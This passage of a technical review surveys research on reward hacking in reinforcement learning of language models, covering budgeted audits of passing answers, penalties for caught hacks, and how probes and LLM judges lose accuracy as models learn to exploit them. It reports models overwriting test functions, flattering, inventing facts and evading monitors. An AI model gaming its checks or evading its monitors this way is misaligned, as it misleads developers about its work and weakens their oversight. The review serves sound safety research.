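Because z is relative to the group, the method penalizes some answers in nearly every group, even when none of them is a hack. In a group of honest answers, those with above-average scores lose all their reward or more when α = 2. In a group made up entirely of hacks, those with below-average scores keep a reward of 3.5. Even so, the method barely reduced performance when training in an environment without the loophole, with Phi-4-mini solving 15.0% of problems instead of 15.2%. Learning may have continued because correct answers would still earn more than failures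 on average.

The method left far more hacking than the reference-check penalty in *Steering RL Training*, which reduced Qwen3-4B's hacking to about 0% in a similar environment. Its advantage over the LLM judge was also modest, and Wu and Tang do not report how many seeds they used for the comparison. They also did not test a penalty based on a text search for a new `run_tests()` function.

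## Spending a limited number of reliable checks

The penalties that eliminated hacking on LeetCode relied on running a reference check on every passing answer, which is impractical for some tasks. For example, an agent that fixes bugs in a large software project needs a sandbox to run the project's tests, and *Scalable Supervising Software Agents with Patch Reasoner* (2025) describes building and running such sandboxes as heavy and fragile. A developer may then trust the check but be able to run it on only some rollouts, and must choose which ones.

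Answers that fail the training test cannot be hacks, so only passing answers need checking. Li and colleagues therefore set the number of checks to a fraction p of the passing answers in each batch. When hacking declines, fewer answers pass, so the number of checks also falls.

### Checking the groups with the fewest passes first

Their method, the low-pass budgeted audit, works as follows at each training step:

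1. Count the passing answers in each group and leave out groups that have none.
2. Sort the groups from the fewest passes to the most, with ties in random order.
3. Check every passing answer in the first group, then in the next, for as long as a whole group fits into the remaining budget.
4. At the first group that does not fit, divide the remaining budget by the group's number of passes. Check the whole group with that probability, then stop.
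5. Give every caught hack the reflected penalty, which is −2.5 on LeetCode.

A batch of four groups with 2, 5, 9 and 14 passing answers has 30 passes, so a budget of one third allows 10 checks. The first two groups use seven. The third group needs nine checks but only three remain, so the trainer checks the whole group with probability 1/3. It never checks the group with 14 passes. Each step uses either 7 or 16 checks, and the average is 10.

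### What a check is worth

The order follows from GRPO's advantage formula, which gives a hack the largest advantage when few other answers in its group pass. If every passing answer in the batch is a hack and all failures earn the same reward, checking a whole group reverses the sign of each hack's advantage. Each check therefore changes one advantage by twice its original size.

| Passes in a group of 16 | Advantage of each unchecked hack | Change per check | Combined advantage of the group's hacks |
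|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.56 | 5.12 | 5.12 |
| 5 | 1.44 | 2.87 | 7.18 |
| 9 | 0.85 | 1.71 | 7.69 |
| 14 | 0.37 | 0.73 | 5.12 |

A check in the group with two passes changes the update seven times as much as one in the group with 14. Without any checks, the hacks have a combined advantage of about +25. The low-pass audit lowers this to −4.6 on average, so the update discourages hacking overall. Checking each group with probability 1/3 would also use 10 checks on average, but the combined advantage would still be +8.4. In a batch like this one, random checks can make the update discourage hacking only if they cover more than half of the groups.

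Li and colleagues prove that the low-pass order is best whenever the value of a check does not rise with the number of passes in the group. The proof treats spending the budget as a knapsack problem, choosing the checks with the most value per unit of budget first. It compares only methods that check whole groups, choose them by their number of passes, and give every caught hack the same reward.

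In Countdown-Code, a selection rule that used the true labels to choose what to check suppressed hacking with 648 checks, while the low-pass audit needed 1,403. A trainer would not have those labels in advance. A probe or a code rule might approximate them, but Li and colleagues did not try that combination.

The condition about value can fail when groups with few passes contain mostly honest solutions to hard problems and groups with many passes contain mostly hacks. In the simple case where a group's passes are either all hacks or all correct, a check on a group with 14 passes is worth as much as a check on a group with two only if the 14-pass group is seven times as likely to consist of hacks. Checking a group in which all 16 answers are hacks has no value, because its advantages are zero with or without the penalty.

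To see how often the condition matters in practice, the researchers took 72 combinations of training stage, penalty and budget, each with about 1,000 prompts, and scored each combination on two measures. The low-pass order was the best available in 123 of the resulting 144 cases and very close to the best in the others.

### Results on LeetCode and Countdown-Code

The LeetCode experiments used the same Qwen3-4B checkpoint and number of steps (40) as the tests of the reflected penalty. The budget allowed checks on a third of the passing answers. Li and colleagues compared the low-pass audit with two random alternatives that used the same penalty and budget rule. One checked whole groups in random order, and the other checked single answers at random. The table gives each method's range over three seeds and the results of one run without checks. Hacks and attempts are percentages of all rollouts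 in the last ten steps.

| Answers checked | Hacks | Attempted hacks | Checks used |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.40 | 98.28 | 0 |
| Random answers | 45.62–55.78 | 90.86–93.01 | About 2,650 |
| Random groups | 36.33–51.68 | 83.67–94.53 | 2,451–2,714 |
| Groups with the fewest passes | 0.00–0.16 | 0.12–0.39 | 1,314–1,385 |

The low-pass audit removed nearly all hacking within about ten steps, while random checks left it close to the level of the run without checks. The audit also used about half as many checks. The random methods checked a third of all passes, and because hacks pass the training test, the continued hacking gave them many more passes to check.

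During the first five steps, when the models were still similar, 55–63% of the low-pass audit's checks found a hack, compared with 44–46% of checks on random groups. This gap is fairly small, so most of the difference in outcome probably comes from which hacks the audit caught, since those in low-pass groups receive the strongest reinforcement.

On 119 test problems, the models trained with random groups hacked in 49–62% of their answers, while those trained with the low-pass audit hacked in at most 0.3%. Both sets of models were about equally accurate. The models that hacked could still solve many of the problems but replaced the test function almost every time. On another set of problems, they hacked in 1.9% of answers to the easiest third and 31.8% of answers to the hardest third.

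A single pair of runs in Countdown-Code gave a similar result. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct started with hacks in about a quarter of its rollouts, and the budget allowed checks on 28% of the passing answers. Hacking ended at 50.12% when random groups were audited and at 0.08% with the low-pass audit, which used 1,403 checks compared with 2,368 for random groups. Here the model trained with the low-pass audit was also 5.3 percentage points more accurate on new puzzles.

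### How small the budget can be

With a budget of 0.2 on LeetCode, the low-pass audit worked in both seeds that Li and colleagues ran, and hacking ended at 0.12% and 0.27%. With a budget of 0.1 it failed in both, and hacking ended at 40.2% and 45.0%. At that budget, the audit covers too few groups to outweigh the reinforcement of the hacks it misses. In the four-group batch, a budget of 0.1 allows three checks, enough for the first group and a one-in-five chance of checking the second. The hacks keep a combined advantage of about +12. That batch is too simple to locate the threshold, though, because the hacks' combined advantage is still slightly positive at 0.2, where the audit worked on LeetCode.

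With the smaller budget, a heavier penalty reduced hacking only temporarily. When the penalty was −11.5 instead of −2.5, hacking fell to 2.0% around steps 16–20 but was back at 10.2% by steps 36–40. When the researchers continued the run with a fresh optimizer, hacking reached 44.9% within ten steps. Part of the reason is that dividing by the group's standard deviation can cancel the size of a penalty.

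Strengthening the correction after that division did work at 0.1. When the researchers multiplied the change in each checked group's advantages by 3.1, hacking ended at 0.04%. This result comes from a single run, which used 456 checks, a third as many as with the larger budget.

The necessary budget probably also depends on how far hacking has spread, so a budget that is enough early on may be too small later. In one pair of runs that started from step 120 instead of step 80, the low-pass audit with a budget of 0.2 left hacks in 31.25% of rollouts.

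### Why targeting needs a real penalty

The low-pass order lost its benefit when a caught hack received only the failure reward. Li and colleagues tested this by checking a fixed number of groups, eight per step, in one LeetCode run for each condition:

| Groups checked | Reward of a caught hack | Hacks in the last ten steps | Checks used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight at random | 0.5 | 42.46% | 4,069 |
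| Eight with the fewest passes | 0.5 | 46.37% | 3,348 |
| Eight with the fewest passes | −2.5 | 0.04% | 1,779 |

The failure reward does little more than cancel the push toward a caught hack, so hacks in unchecked groups continue to earn positive advantages with little to oppose them. As hacking spread in these runs, it also became harder to target with checks. The share of hacks in groups with at least 12 passes rose from about half to more than 80%, and by then the eight groups with the fewest passes contained no more hacks than eight random ones. With the reflected penalty, hacking collapsed before it could spread in this way.

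### Making caught hacks stand in for missed ones

Random checks can also work if the trainer punishes each caught hack enough to make up for those it missed. Inverse-propensity weighting, a method from survey statistics, does this by giving a caught hack the reward

a + (c − a) / p

where a is the reward for passing, c is the reward the hack would get if the trainer checked everything, and p is the chance that the trainer checks a given answer. A hack's average reward is then (1 − p)·a + p·(a + (c − a)/p), which equals c. In Countdown-Code, where a is 1.2, the reflected penalty is −0.8 and p is 0.28, a caught hack receives about −5.94.

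If GRPO only subtracts the group's mean, advantages are a linear function of the rewards, so the weighted rewards produce the same average update as checking every passing answer. Whether the trainer checks whole groups or separate answers affects only the noise in the update.

Dividing by the standard deviation breaks this equivalence, because one extremely low reward greatly increases the group's standard deviation. Suppose a group of eight answers contains four hacks and four failures, and the trainer catches one hack. That hack's advantage is −2.42, close to the lowest possible in a group of eight. The three missed hacks still get +0.59 each, more than the failures' +0.17. A full check would have given each hack −0.94. Averaged over the number of hacks the trainer might catch, the four hacks' combined advantage is +0.13 with weighting, −3.74 with a full check and +3.74 with no check,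 so the weighting cancels the push toward hacking but does not reverse it. In training, one run with the division ended with 19.06% hacks, and one without it ended with 0.82%.

Sakib, Ahmed and Rahman avoid the problem by correcting the advantages instead of the rewards. According to Li and colleagues, who describe and test the method from an October 2026 blog post, the trainer first computes each group's advantages from the training test as usual. It then checks the whole group with probability q. If it does check, it recomputes the advantages with the penalties included and sets

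corrected advantage = A_test + (A_full − A_test) / q

If the trainer does not check a group, the group's advantages stay the same. For example, take q = 1/3 and a group whose passes are all hacks. A hack that would ordinarily get an advantage of A gets −5A if the trainer checks the group and A if it does not. The average is −A, the same as with a full check. This holds with or without division by the standard deviation, because the trainer applies the correction after that step.

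### The accuracy that noisy corrections lose

Both corrections reduced hacking in Countdown-Code, but the resulting models were worse at the puzzles. Li and colleagues ran three seeds of each correction and compared each run's accuracy on 1,000 new puzzles with that of the low-pass audit at the same seed. They ran the inverse-propensity method without dividing by the standard deviation, because the method is unbiased only without that step.

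| Method | Checks used | Accuracy compared with the low-pass audit |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse-propensity weighting | 1,225–1,355 | 6.1 to 11.8 points lower |
| Group-level correction | 1,429 in the first seed | 8.0 to 11.5 points lower |
| Check of every passing answer | 4,931–5,089 | From 2.2 points lower to 2.1 points higher |

The low-pass audit itself used about 1,400 checks. The final hacking rate was below 1% in every run with inverse-propensity weighting and between 0.35% and 2.19% with the group-level correction.

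The token limit explains little of the accuracy lost with inverse-propensity weighting. With that method, 3.3–13.9% of the answers reached the limit of 2,048 tokens before they ended, but when the researchers let the model continue all 1,779 of these answers to 4,096 tokens, only nine became correct. The different treatment of the standard deviation does not explain the gap either, because the low-pass audit became slightly more accurate when the researchers removed its division by the standard deviation.

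Both corrections are designed to produce the same average update as a full check, which did about as well as the low-pass audit. The damage must therefore come from the noise in individual updates or from the choice of groups. A further run supports this: the researchers kept the group-level correction but made checks more likely in groups with few passes, and accuracy rose by 6.8 points, to within about a point of the low-pass audit. They chose those probabilities by checking all 5,250 passing answers in a separate set of 1,000 groups, more than three times the 1,498 checks used in the training run.

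On LeetCode, the group-level correction did about as well as the low-pass audit. It suppressed hacking in two of three seeds and left 3.44% in the third, with no detectable loss of accuracy. But accuracy on those problems hardly changed even when hacking was widespread, so this comparison could easily have missed a loss.

The best use of a check depends on whether the goal is to measure a model or to train one. Sakib and colleagues recommended checking groups with many passes, the opposite of the low-pass order. They were estimating the training signal on a fixed set of software-engineering sessions, without training a model, and checking such groups reduces the variance of that estimate. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) derives a rule for measuring a fixed agent that checks most often where the outcome is hardest to predict. Even so, uniform random checking had a variance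 only 7.7% above that of the ideal allocation. In training on LeetCode, however, random checks let hacking take over the model.

### When partial checks are enough

Moya and colleagues analyze the gradient to study when a correction based on checked answers achieves "selective control," meaning it makes hacks less likely without making correct answers less likely.

Let g be the direction in the model's weights that raises the pass rate fastest, h the direction that raises the probability of hacks fastest, and h_A the same direction as h but computed only from the hacks that the checks have found. Projected audit correction removes the part of h_A that lies along g, then moves the weights opposite to the remainder with strength λ. This correction has no component along g, so it does not slow the growth of the pass rate at that moment. Any reduction in hacks must then appear as an equal gain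 in correct answers, provided that the training test never rejects a correct answer.

Write h′ and h_A′ for the two hack directions after the part along g has gone. The probability of hacks falls if

λ (h′ · h_A′) > g · h

The right-hand side is the rate at which ordinary training makes hacks more likely. The left-hand side is the strength of the correction, which is positive only if the checked hacks point in roughly the same direction as all the hacks together. Checking everything guarantees that it is positive as long as h′ is not zero, but checking a sample can be enough. The condition must also keep holding as the model changes, since hacks found early may be a poor guide to those that appear later.

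A reusable exploit, such as replacing run_tests(), should meet this condition more easily than a collection of unrelated bugs, because making a few uses of it less likely should make the others less likely too.

Moya and colleagues tested the method with Qwen2-0.5B on a task where the model replaces digits according to rules. The training test depended only on the last two digits of the result. Each prompt also contained a hint with the right last two digits but a wrong beginning, so copying it was a hack. The researchers fine-tuned the model on a mixture including 30% correct answers and 30% hacks, then trained it with GRPO for 20 rounds, using five seeds. Without a correction, 99.4% of the answers passed the test but only 2.2% were right. Accuracy was 97.2% when the trainer checked every accepted answer and 95.2% when it checked a random quarter of them.

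This is about as favourable a case as one could design, because there is only one hack and the model often produces it from the start. The method did much worse in Countdown-Code. Li and colleagues found that the original rule ruined the model within one step when they trained all its weights, so they adapted the projection to their optimizer. With the adapted version and a budget of 0.28, hacking rose to 64.80%, whereas it ended at 15.20% without the projection. These were single runs, and the original guarantees do not apply to the adapted method. However, the result illustrates a problem that Moya and colleagues acknowledge. A correction estimated from a few heavily weighted checks is noisy and can fail to oppose hacking on a given step.

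### Predicting a run from its starting state

The condition on gradients is hard to measure in a real training run, but the combined advantage of the hacks is simpler and addresses a similar question. Before a run, Li and colleagues sampled answers to about 1,000 prompts from the starting checkpoint and calculated the advantages the hacks would get, on average, under the planned checking method. They predicted that hacks would fall below 2% of rollouts by the last ten steps if the total was negative, and make up at least 10% if it was positive.

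The prediction was right for 33 of 39 runs. The researchers recorded 16 of the 39 predictions before the runs started, and 13 of those were right. The other three runs ended between the two thresholds, each nearer to the predicted side. The correct predictions included those for budgets of 0.1 and 0.2, where the same method produced opposite outcomes. The remaining three errors came from runs with the heavy penalty of −11.5.

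A developer could use this prediction to rule out a plan before training, but making it requires reliable labels for every passing answer in the sample. In one Countdown-Code sample, that took 5,250 checks, nearly four times as many as a run with the low-pass audit. Using that many checks makes sense mainly for comparing several plans from the same checkpoint.

Only the sign of the total was informative, not its size. The researchers also designed a rule that checked parts of groups and adjusted itself during training. This rule made the total more negative than the low-pass audit did, but in the run from step 120 it ended with more hacking, 47.81% compared with 31.25%. The researchers have not compared the predictions with a simple baseline. The 39 runs also come from two environments and closely related methods, so the success rate could be lower elsewhere.

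### Conditions that remain untested

All the training runs by Li and colleagues lasted 40 steps, except the continuation with the heavy penalty, in which hacking returned. The reflected penalty with an adequate budget might prevent this or only delay it. The runs also began with hacks in about a quarter of rollouts. In a run that starts with almost no hacks, most passes in low-pass groups would be genuine solutions to hard problems, so nearly every check would confirm a correct answer. The low-pass order might still catch the first hacks, since a lone hack would be in one of those groups, but nobody has tested it from the beginning of training.

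Both environments have a reference check that is easy to run and almost never wrong. A real project's test suite has gaps, and a model trained against it could learn to exploit those instead. Fragile sandboxes cause the opposite error, failing correct answers when the surrounding software breaks. The low-pass audit would make such errors especially harmful because it checks groups with a single pass first, and a false verdict with the reflected penalty does the most damage to a lone correct answer.

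## Why a verifier's accuracy before training can mislead

Li and colleagues could treat their check as error-free, but probes and LLM judges make mistakes. Developers usually estimate how often by running the verifier on a fixed set of labelled answers from models that never trained against it. Once the verifier's verdicts affect the reward, the model's answers change in response, and the verifier's accuracy can change with them.

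### Random and systematic errors

The harm a verifier's error does depends largely on whether the model can learn to cause it. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, call an error random if its probability depends only on whether the answer is correct. A verifier that reverses one verdict in ten by chance makes random errors at the same rate throughout training. A systematic error depends on something else in the answer, such as a word or a format, so its rate changes as the model learns to write more or fewer answers with that feature.

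Random errors usually weaken the reward signal without changing its direction. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, give a formula for this. Suppose the reward is 1 or 0, and the verifier accepts a share ρ₊ of wrong answers and rejects a share ρ₋ of correct ones. On average, a correct answer then earns more than a wrong one by

J = 1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋

If the verifier reverses 10% of verdicts, J is 0.8. If it reverses half, J is zero and the model has nothing to learn from. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, Qwen2.5-7B scored 72.0% on a mathematics test after training with the rewards reversed on 40% of questions, compared with 75.9% without reversals. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30% were reversed, although J was 0.4, so some models tolerate much less noise than you would expect from the formula.

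Egashira and colleagues tested both kinds of error on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and a seven-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model for up to 500 steps, mainly with DAPO, a variant of GRPO. They added the errors to the verdicts of an exact checker.

| Error added | Effect on true accuracy |
|---|---|
| Reverses 20% or 50% of verdicts on correct answers, or on wrong ones, at random | Rises more slowly to a similar level |
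| Rejects correct answers in a common format | Rises more slowly to a similar level |
| Rejects every answer in English | Rises much more slowly |
| Accepts wrong answers close to the right one | Stops rising too early |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | Stops rising too early |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | Falls to almost zero |

Wrong rejections did limited damage because the model could stop using the rejected format and then learn normally. When the verifier rejected English, for example, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese. Wrong acceptances did more damage because they rewarded the model for answers that were easier to produce than correct ones.

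The two words had different effects because they came with different habits. Answers that began with "Certainly" still did the arithmetic, but answers that mentioned Python contained imitation code followed by an invented result. According to Gupta and Joshi, the final scores were 85.6% with a correct verifier, 64.3% with "Certainly" and 0.6% with "python". Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with the conditional advantage of a pattern t:

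C(t) = average true advantage of the answers that contain t

The true advantage is the one the exact checker would give. Patterns that were common before training led to collapse when C(t) was negative and to a plateau when it was positive. Less common patterns with a negative C(t) tended to disappear. But even those appeared in at least 5% of answers, and the LeetCode exploit took over from a far lower starting rate, so a developer can't assume that a rare exploit will die out.

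The verifier's error rate before training did not predict how well the models turned out. Egashira and colleagues took the verifier that accepted near misses and made it accept only those on one side of the right answer. This halved the range of wrong answers it accepted, but the models trained with it ended up worse, especially Olmo. The one-sided reward probably pushed their estimates too high or too low.

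### Real verifiers compared with simulated ones

Wong and colleagues made a similar comparison on LeetCode, training Qwen3-4B for 400 steps with ten seeds per method. The verifiers were their general deception probe and an LLM judge, a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters. The penalty for a flagged answer was 3.0, equal to the full reward for passing. On labelled answers, the judge was 86% accurate and the probe 76%, yet most runs with either penalty ended in hacking. Models trained with the judge were slightly better at programming than the untrained model, and those trained with the probe were slightly worse.

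The researchers also simulated verifiers with random errors by reversing 10%, 30% or 50% of the reference check's labels. The simulated verifiers with 90% and 70% accuracy prevented hacking at least as well as real verifiers that were equally or more accurate, and the models trained with them learned to program at least as well. Wong and colleagues conclude that a verifier's resistance to exploitation may matter more than its initial accuracy.

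Average rewards help explain why the 90% verifier worked. When hacking broke out, the model was solving about 35% of problems. An honest attempt earned about 1.25 on average: 0.5 for compiling plus 1.05 for passing, minus 0.3 for false alarms. A hack earned only 0.8, as in the 2025 runs with 10% of labels reversed. The table repeats this calculation for the other verifiers, using their error rates on labelled answers.

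| Verifier | Hacks flagged | Honest answers flagged | Average reward for hacking | Average reward for trying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, 90% accurate | 90% | 10% | 0.80 | 1.25 |
| Simulated, 70% accurate | 70% | 30% | 1.40 | 0.65 |
| LLM judge | 67% | 3.5% | 1.48 | 1.45 |
| Probe | 51% | 9.6% | 1.97 | 1.26 |

With the probe, hacking earned more reward on average than trying to solve the task, even if the model never learned to exploit the probe's mistakes. With the judge, the two earned about the same. Part of the problem was therefore that both verifiers missed too many hacks. But that can't fully explain the results, because the simulated 70% verifier favoured hacking by a much wider margin than the judge and still performed at least as well. The more likely reason is that the model could learn which hacks the judge missed, whereas the simulated verifier's misses followed no pattern.

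The calculation also depends on the model's solve rate. At 20%, roughly where Qwen3-4B started, an honest attempt would earn 0.8 with the 90% verifier, the same as a hack.

### How far accuracy fell

The models learned to make the verifiers less accurate. In the first three runs with the Qwen3 judge as a penalty, its accuracy fell by 43%. The accuracy of three other judges, which had played no part in training, fell by 30–34% on answers from those runs.

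The probe's accuracy fell in two stages in every run that used it as a penalty. At first, the model produced more of the hacks that the probe already missed. The probe also began to miss hacks it would previously have caught, but only after hacking had become dominant. To detect this second stage, Wong and colleagues scored the same answers twice, once using activations from the trained model and once using activations from the original. Scores from the trained model's activations were 0.24 lower on average, on a scale from 0 to 1.

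The probe trained on LeetCode hacks worked better. The researchers repeated the three unmonitored runs that its training examples came from, using the same seeds but adding the probe as a penalty. Because the seed mostly determines the order of the problems, these runs closely resembled the originals. The model did not learn to hack in any of them, and the probe's scores did not shift. With seven new seeds, the probe still suppressed hacking, but its scores fell by 0.32, at least as much as the general probe's. Full protection therefore seems to require a probe built for the particular run, which means training the model twice.

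More capable judges also lost less accuracy. GLM 5.1, with 754 billion parameters, was 85% accurate on the labelled answers, almost the same as the Qwen3 judge. But models trained with GLM 5.1 solved 19.4% of test problems, compared with 12.7% for those trained with the Qwen3 judge. Letting the judge reason before its verdict helped Qwen3 and hurt GLM 5.1, so reasoning does not reliably help. Four judges are too few to establish how much capability helps.

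### Sensitivity and penalty size

A developer can make a verifier stricter without retraining it by lowering the score at which it flags an answer or by raising the penalty. Wong and colleagues varied both and compared the settings by dividing the average penalty by the average of the other rewards during the first 20 steps. The model learned to hack less often in runs where this ratio was higher (a correlation of −0.65). Small penalties and insensitive verifiers did not stop hacking at all. In those runs, hacking earned enough reward despite an occasional penalty, so the model did not have to exploit the verifier.

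However, a higher ratio also went with a larger fall in the probe's scores, though the correlation was weak (−0.24). At the highest setting, the penalty was twice the reward for passing and rose with the probe's score, so nearly every answer lost some reward. Four in ten of these runs collapsed, meaning the model wrote only wrong answers that the probe did not flag, and Wong and colleagues count this as hacking. Collapse was rare overall, with 12 cases in 670 runs.

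Screening removes the incentive to lower the probe's score, because an unflagged answer gains nothing over a flagged one. The probe's scores did not shift with screening, but hacking still spread through hacks the probe already missed. Screening did not help the judge. Even when the reference check was used for screening, the model learned to hack in four of ten runs, because correct answers that overwrote the test function stayed in the update.

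### Medical advice and biographies

The researchers then applied these lessons to two other tasks. They made the verifiers more sensitive and replaced some hard problems with easier ones, then used the probe for screening and a more capable judge for the penalty.

In the medical conversations that partly reward flattery, the original probe did not reduce hacking. The improved set-up lowered the hack rate by 22.4 percentage points, to the level of models trained without the loophole, while performance fell by only 1.2 points. The improved judge lowered the hack rate by 23.2 points with no loss of performance.

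Only the medical probe's threshold changed. At the original threshold, the probe caught 18% of hacks, flagged 10% of honest answers and was 62% accurate. At the new threshold, it caught 75%, flagged 48% of honest answers and was 61% accurate. The accuracy figures alone give little reason to prefer either threshold.

The second task was to write a one-paragraph biography of a famous person. The reward combined the number of factual claims (weighted double), the share of them that a Wikipedia article supported, and the quality of the writing. Within 200 steps, unmonitored models were filling their biographies with invented details, and the share of supported claims fell from 23% to 11%. Neither verifier helped in its original form. The improved judge cut the hack rate by 86.2 percentage points, and 32% of claims were then supported, compared with 49% for models trained without the extra weight.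 The improved probe cut it by only 9 points. It had caught 68% of hacks in labelled examples, but only about 30% of those that appeared during training.

### Why the 2025 results looked better

These results seem to contradict *Steering RL Training* (2025), in which no model trained with a probe penalty learned to hack. Both studies trained Qwen3-4B on the same LeetCode problems with the same penalty, but the 2025 study used only three seeds per method and half as many training steps.

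Three clean runs are weak evidence. A method that fails in 60% of runs would produce three clean runs about 6% of the time, and the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is 63%. Run length probably matters less, because the later probe runs went wrong within their first 200 steps.

The verifiers also differed in sensitivity. Nearly all the 2025 probe's mistakes were false alarms, so at about 80% accuracy it must have flagged about a fifth of honest answers, twice the share that the 2026 probe flagged on labelled answers. The 2025 judge caught 85–95% of hacks, while the Qwen3 judge caught 67%. The 2025 verifiers were therefore already close to the sensitive settings that worked best in 2026, but no experiment has separated the effect of sensitivity from the effects of the probe's training data, the choice of judge and luck.

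### A small verifier for mathematics

A verifier can fail in the same way when its verdict is the reward itself rather than a penalty. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on mathematics problems. A program first compared each answer with the known solution. Such programs rarely accept a wrong answer, but they reject many correct ones written in unexpected formats, so a 1.5-billion-parameter language model rechecked every rejected answer.

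The trained model's best average score on six benchmarks was 57.3% with an off-the-shelf second verifier and 55.0% with the program alone. The researchers then fine-tuned the second verifier to judge answers better. On rejected answers, its recall rose from 0.49 to 0.62 and its precision from 0.68 to 0.73. But the model trained with the fine-tuned verifier reached a best score of only 55.6%.

To find out why, Huang and colleagues had GPT-4o independently grade the model's answers to 1,000 training questions at each checkpoint. The training reward and GPT-4o's grades agreed until about iteration 450. The reward then jumped while the grades did not, and near the end of training the grades fell steeply. The model had found answers that the fine-tuned verifier wrongly accepted.

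The off-the-shelf verifier did not fail in training, but when the researchers tested it with deliberately misleading answers, it accepted between 5% and 26% of them, depending on the type. The fine-tuned verifier did worse on five of the six types in the paper's main comparison. Huang and colleagues suspect that Qwen2.5-7B was not strong enough to exploit the original verifier, so a stronger model might be able to.

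Verifiers that give a verdict without writing out their reasoning were much harder to mislead. One with half a billion parameters accepted at most 0.4% of the misleading answers in that comparison, so size does not explain the difference. In a full training run with a three-billion-parameter version, the reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's grades.

### Seven flawed verifiers against an exact one

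GPT-4o makes mistakes too, so the gap between its grades and the reward is only an estimate. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) uses a task in which a program can calculate the true reward exactly. A model reads a request for access to a computer system and explains which of ten features led the system to allow or block it. Because there are only 124,416 possible requests, the program can work out which features matter in each case. A good explanation names those features and no others.

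The researchers built seven kinds of flawed verifier and trained a four-billion-parameter model against each for 150 steps. Before training, they measured each verifier's selection error, which is how often it picks the worse of two explanations. The model's true score started at 0.731. The table gives results for five of the seven kinds and the exact verifier, with two values where there were two seeds.

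| Verifier | Selection error | True score after training |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Cannot distinguish three similar features | 0.030 | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Misreads each feature 5% of the time | 0.043 | 0.821 |
| Misreads each feature 15% of the time | 0.143 | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Misreads each feature 30% of the time | 0.308 | 0.641 |
| Ignores irrelevant features, rewards naming the relevant ones | 0.132 | 0.692 |
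| Rewards any set of features that determines the decision | 0.208 | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Checks only the decision, not the reasons | 0.504 | 0.714 |

The other two, an LLM judge and a verifier with one outdated access rule, did little harm. They sometimes scored explanations too low but usually ranked them correctly, and GRPO depends mostly on the ranking within a group.

The model learned to list more irrelevant features when trained with either of the two verifiers that did not penalize them. With the one that rewarded any sufficient set, the reported score on new requests reached 0.940 while the true score fell to 0.667. With the verifier that checked only the decision, almost every answer was already right and earned full reward, so the model learned nothing in 137 of the 150 steps.

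Random errors also did harm here. Each explanation has ten features, so a verifier that misreads each feature 15% of the time misreads at least one in about 80% of explanations, and the model trained with it ended below its starting score. But the noisy verifier's reported score was also low, so a developer would have had a sign that something was wrong, whereas the verifiers that the model exploited reported near-perfect scores.

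Arunkumar and colleagues repeated the test of the sufficient-set verifier ten times with other software, models and settings. The verifier lowered the true score every time, clearly in seven cases, but the drop was only 0.02 to 0.10, compared with 0.22 in the original test. Selection error is therefore more useful for warning of a problem than for predicting its size.

### Testing a verifier before relying on it

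Before training starts, a developer can measure separately how many hacks the verifier catches and how many honest answers it flags, then calculate the average reward for hacking and for honest attempts. If hacking has the higher average reward, the penalty or the threshold needs to change. The developer can then read the hacks the verifier missed. If they share a pattern, the model can probably learn it. Egashira and colleagues estimated each pattern's frequency and conditional advantage before any training, from about 10,000 of the model's answers.

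A short trial run can reveal problems that testing the verifier on a fixed set of answers does not. The trial should use several seeds and the same model as the full run, since a stronger model may exploit mistakes that a weaker one never finds. But a trial that finds no problems doesn't guarantee that the full run will have none, since the mathematics verifier seemed reliable for the first 450 iterations.

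The full run therefore needs a separate check that never affects the reward. Huang and colleagues used GPT-4o for this. The check should cover a random sample of passing answers, including unflagged ones, because the missed hacks are among the unflagged answers. If the verifier is an LLM judge, a second judge is a poor choice, since Wong and colleagues found that judges outside the training run also lost much of their accuracy. A protected test suite is better where one exists.

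If the reserved check finds a problem, the developer could use that check to set the reward on some steps. Egashira and colleagues found that using the exact checker on one step in ten mostly eliminated the plateaus, but preventing a collapse required using it on every other step. The developer would then need a fresh reserved check, since the old one would be part of the reward.

Tracking the verifier's accuracy throughout training is also useful, but its accuracy on the model's current answers can be misleading. In one LeetCode run with a very sensitive probe, the model never learned to hack. The probe flagged about 60% of answers at the start, all of them honest, and almost none by the end, so it seemed to have become much more accurate. But when Wong and colleagues tested it on saved hacks from other runs, its recall had fallen from 89% to 48%, so it would have missed about half of the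 hacks if the model had started hacking later.

A developer can use saved hacks to track a probe during training, because the probe's scores depend on the changing model. Saved hacks can't show whether an LLM judge is getting worse, because neither the judge nor the saved answers change, so the developer has to label new answers as training proceeds. About 50 newly labelled hacks are enough to notice a fall in recall from 90% to 60%, since the standard error of each estimate is only 4 to 7 percentage points.

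## Reducing hacking without flagging answers

Models can learn to evade a verifier, so a developer may prefer methods that don't flag answers. These methods change the prompt, the training loss or the choice of problems. A successful hack still earns the same reward, so the methods have to stop the model from discovering the hack or from using it after training. A lightweight verifier is worth building only if it works better than these methods.

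### Forbidding the hack

The simplest method is to tell the model not to cheat. Khalifa and colleagues tried two versions of this instruction in Countdown-Code, on a Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct model they had fine-tuned on data with 1.2% hacks. The lenient version told the model to leave the test file alone and fill in the expression with legitimate arithmetic. The strict version also banned any trick for getting around the checks and warned that an attempt would invalidate the solution.

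Both versions of the prompt brought hacking below 20%, and did so faster than discounted rewards. The true reward settled near 40% with the lenient wording and fell to zero with the strict wording. It was about 78% when the researchers had filtered the hacks out of the fine-tuning data. The low hack rate under the strict prompt was not useful, because the model had stopped solving puzzles altogether.

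Khalifa and colleagues do not explain the collapse. GRPO may have made it permanent, because the training reward also included credit for correct formatting. When no answer in a group passes, the rewards differ only by this credit, so training does nothing to restore the arithmetic. This would not explain why the model stopped solving puzzles in the first place.

Prohibiting a hack can also fail to stop it, as it usually did for the four models that Golechha and colleagues trained. The developer also has to know what to forbid. In Countdown-Code, anyone who knows that the model might edit the test file can simply compare the files and penalize the edits.

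### Permitting the hack during training

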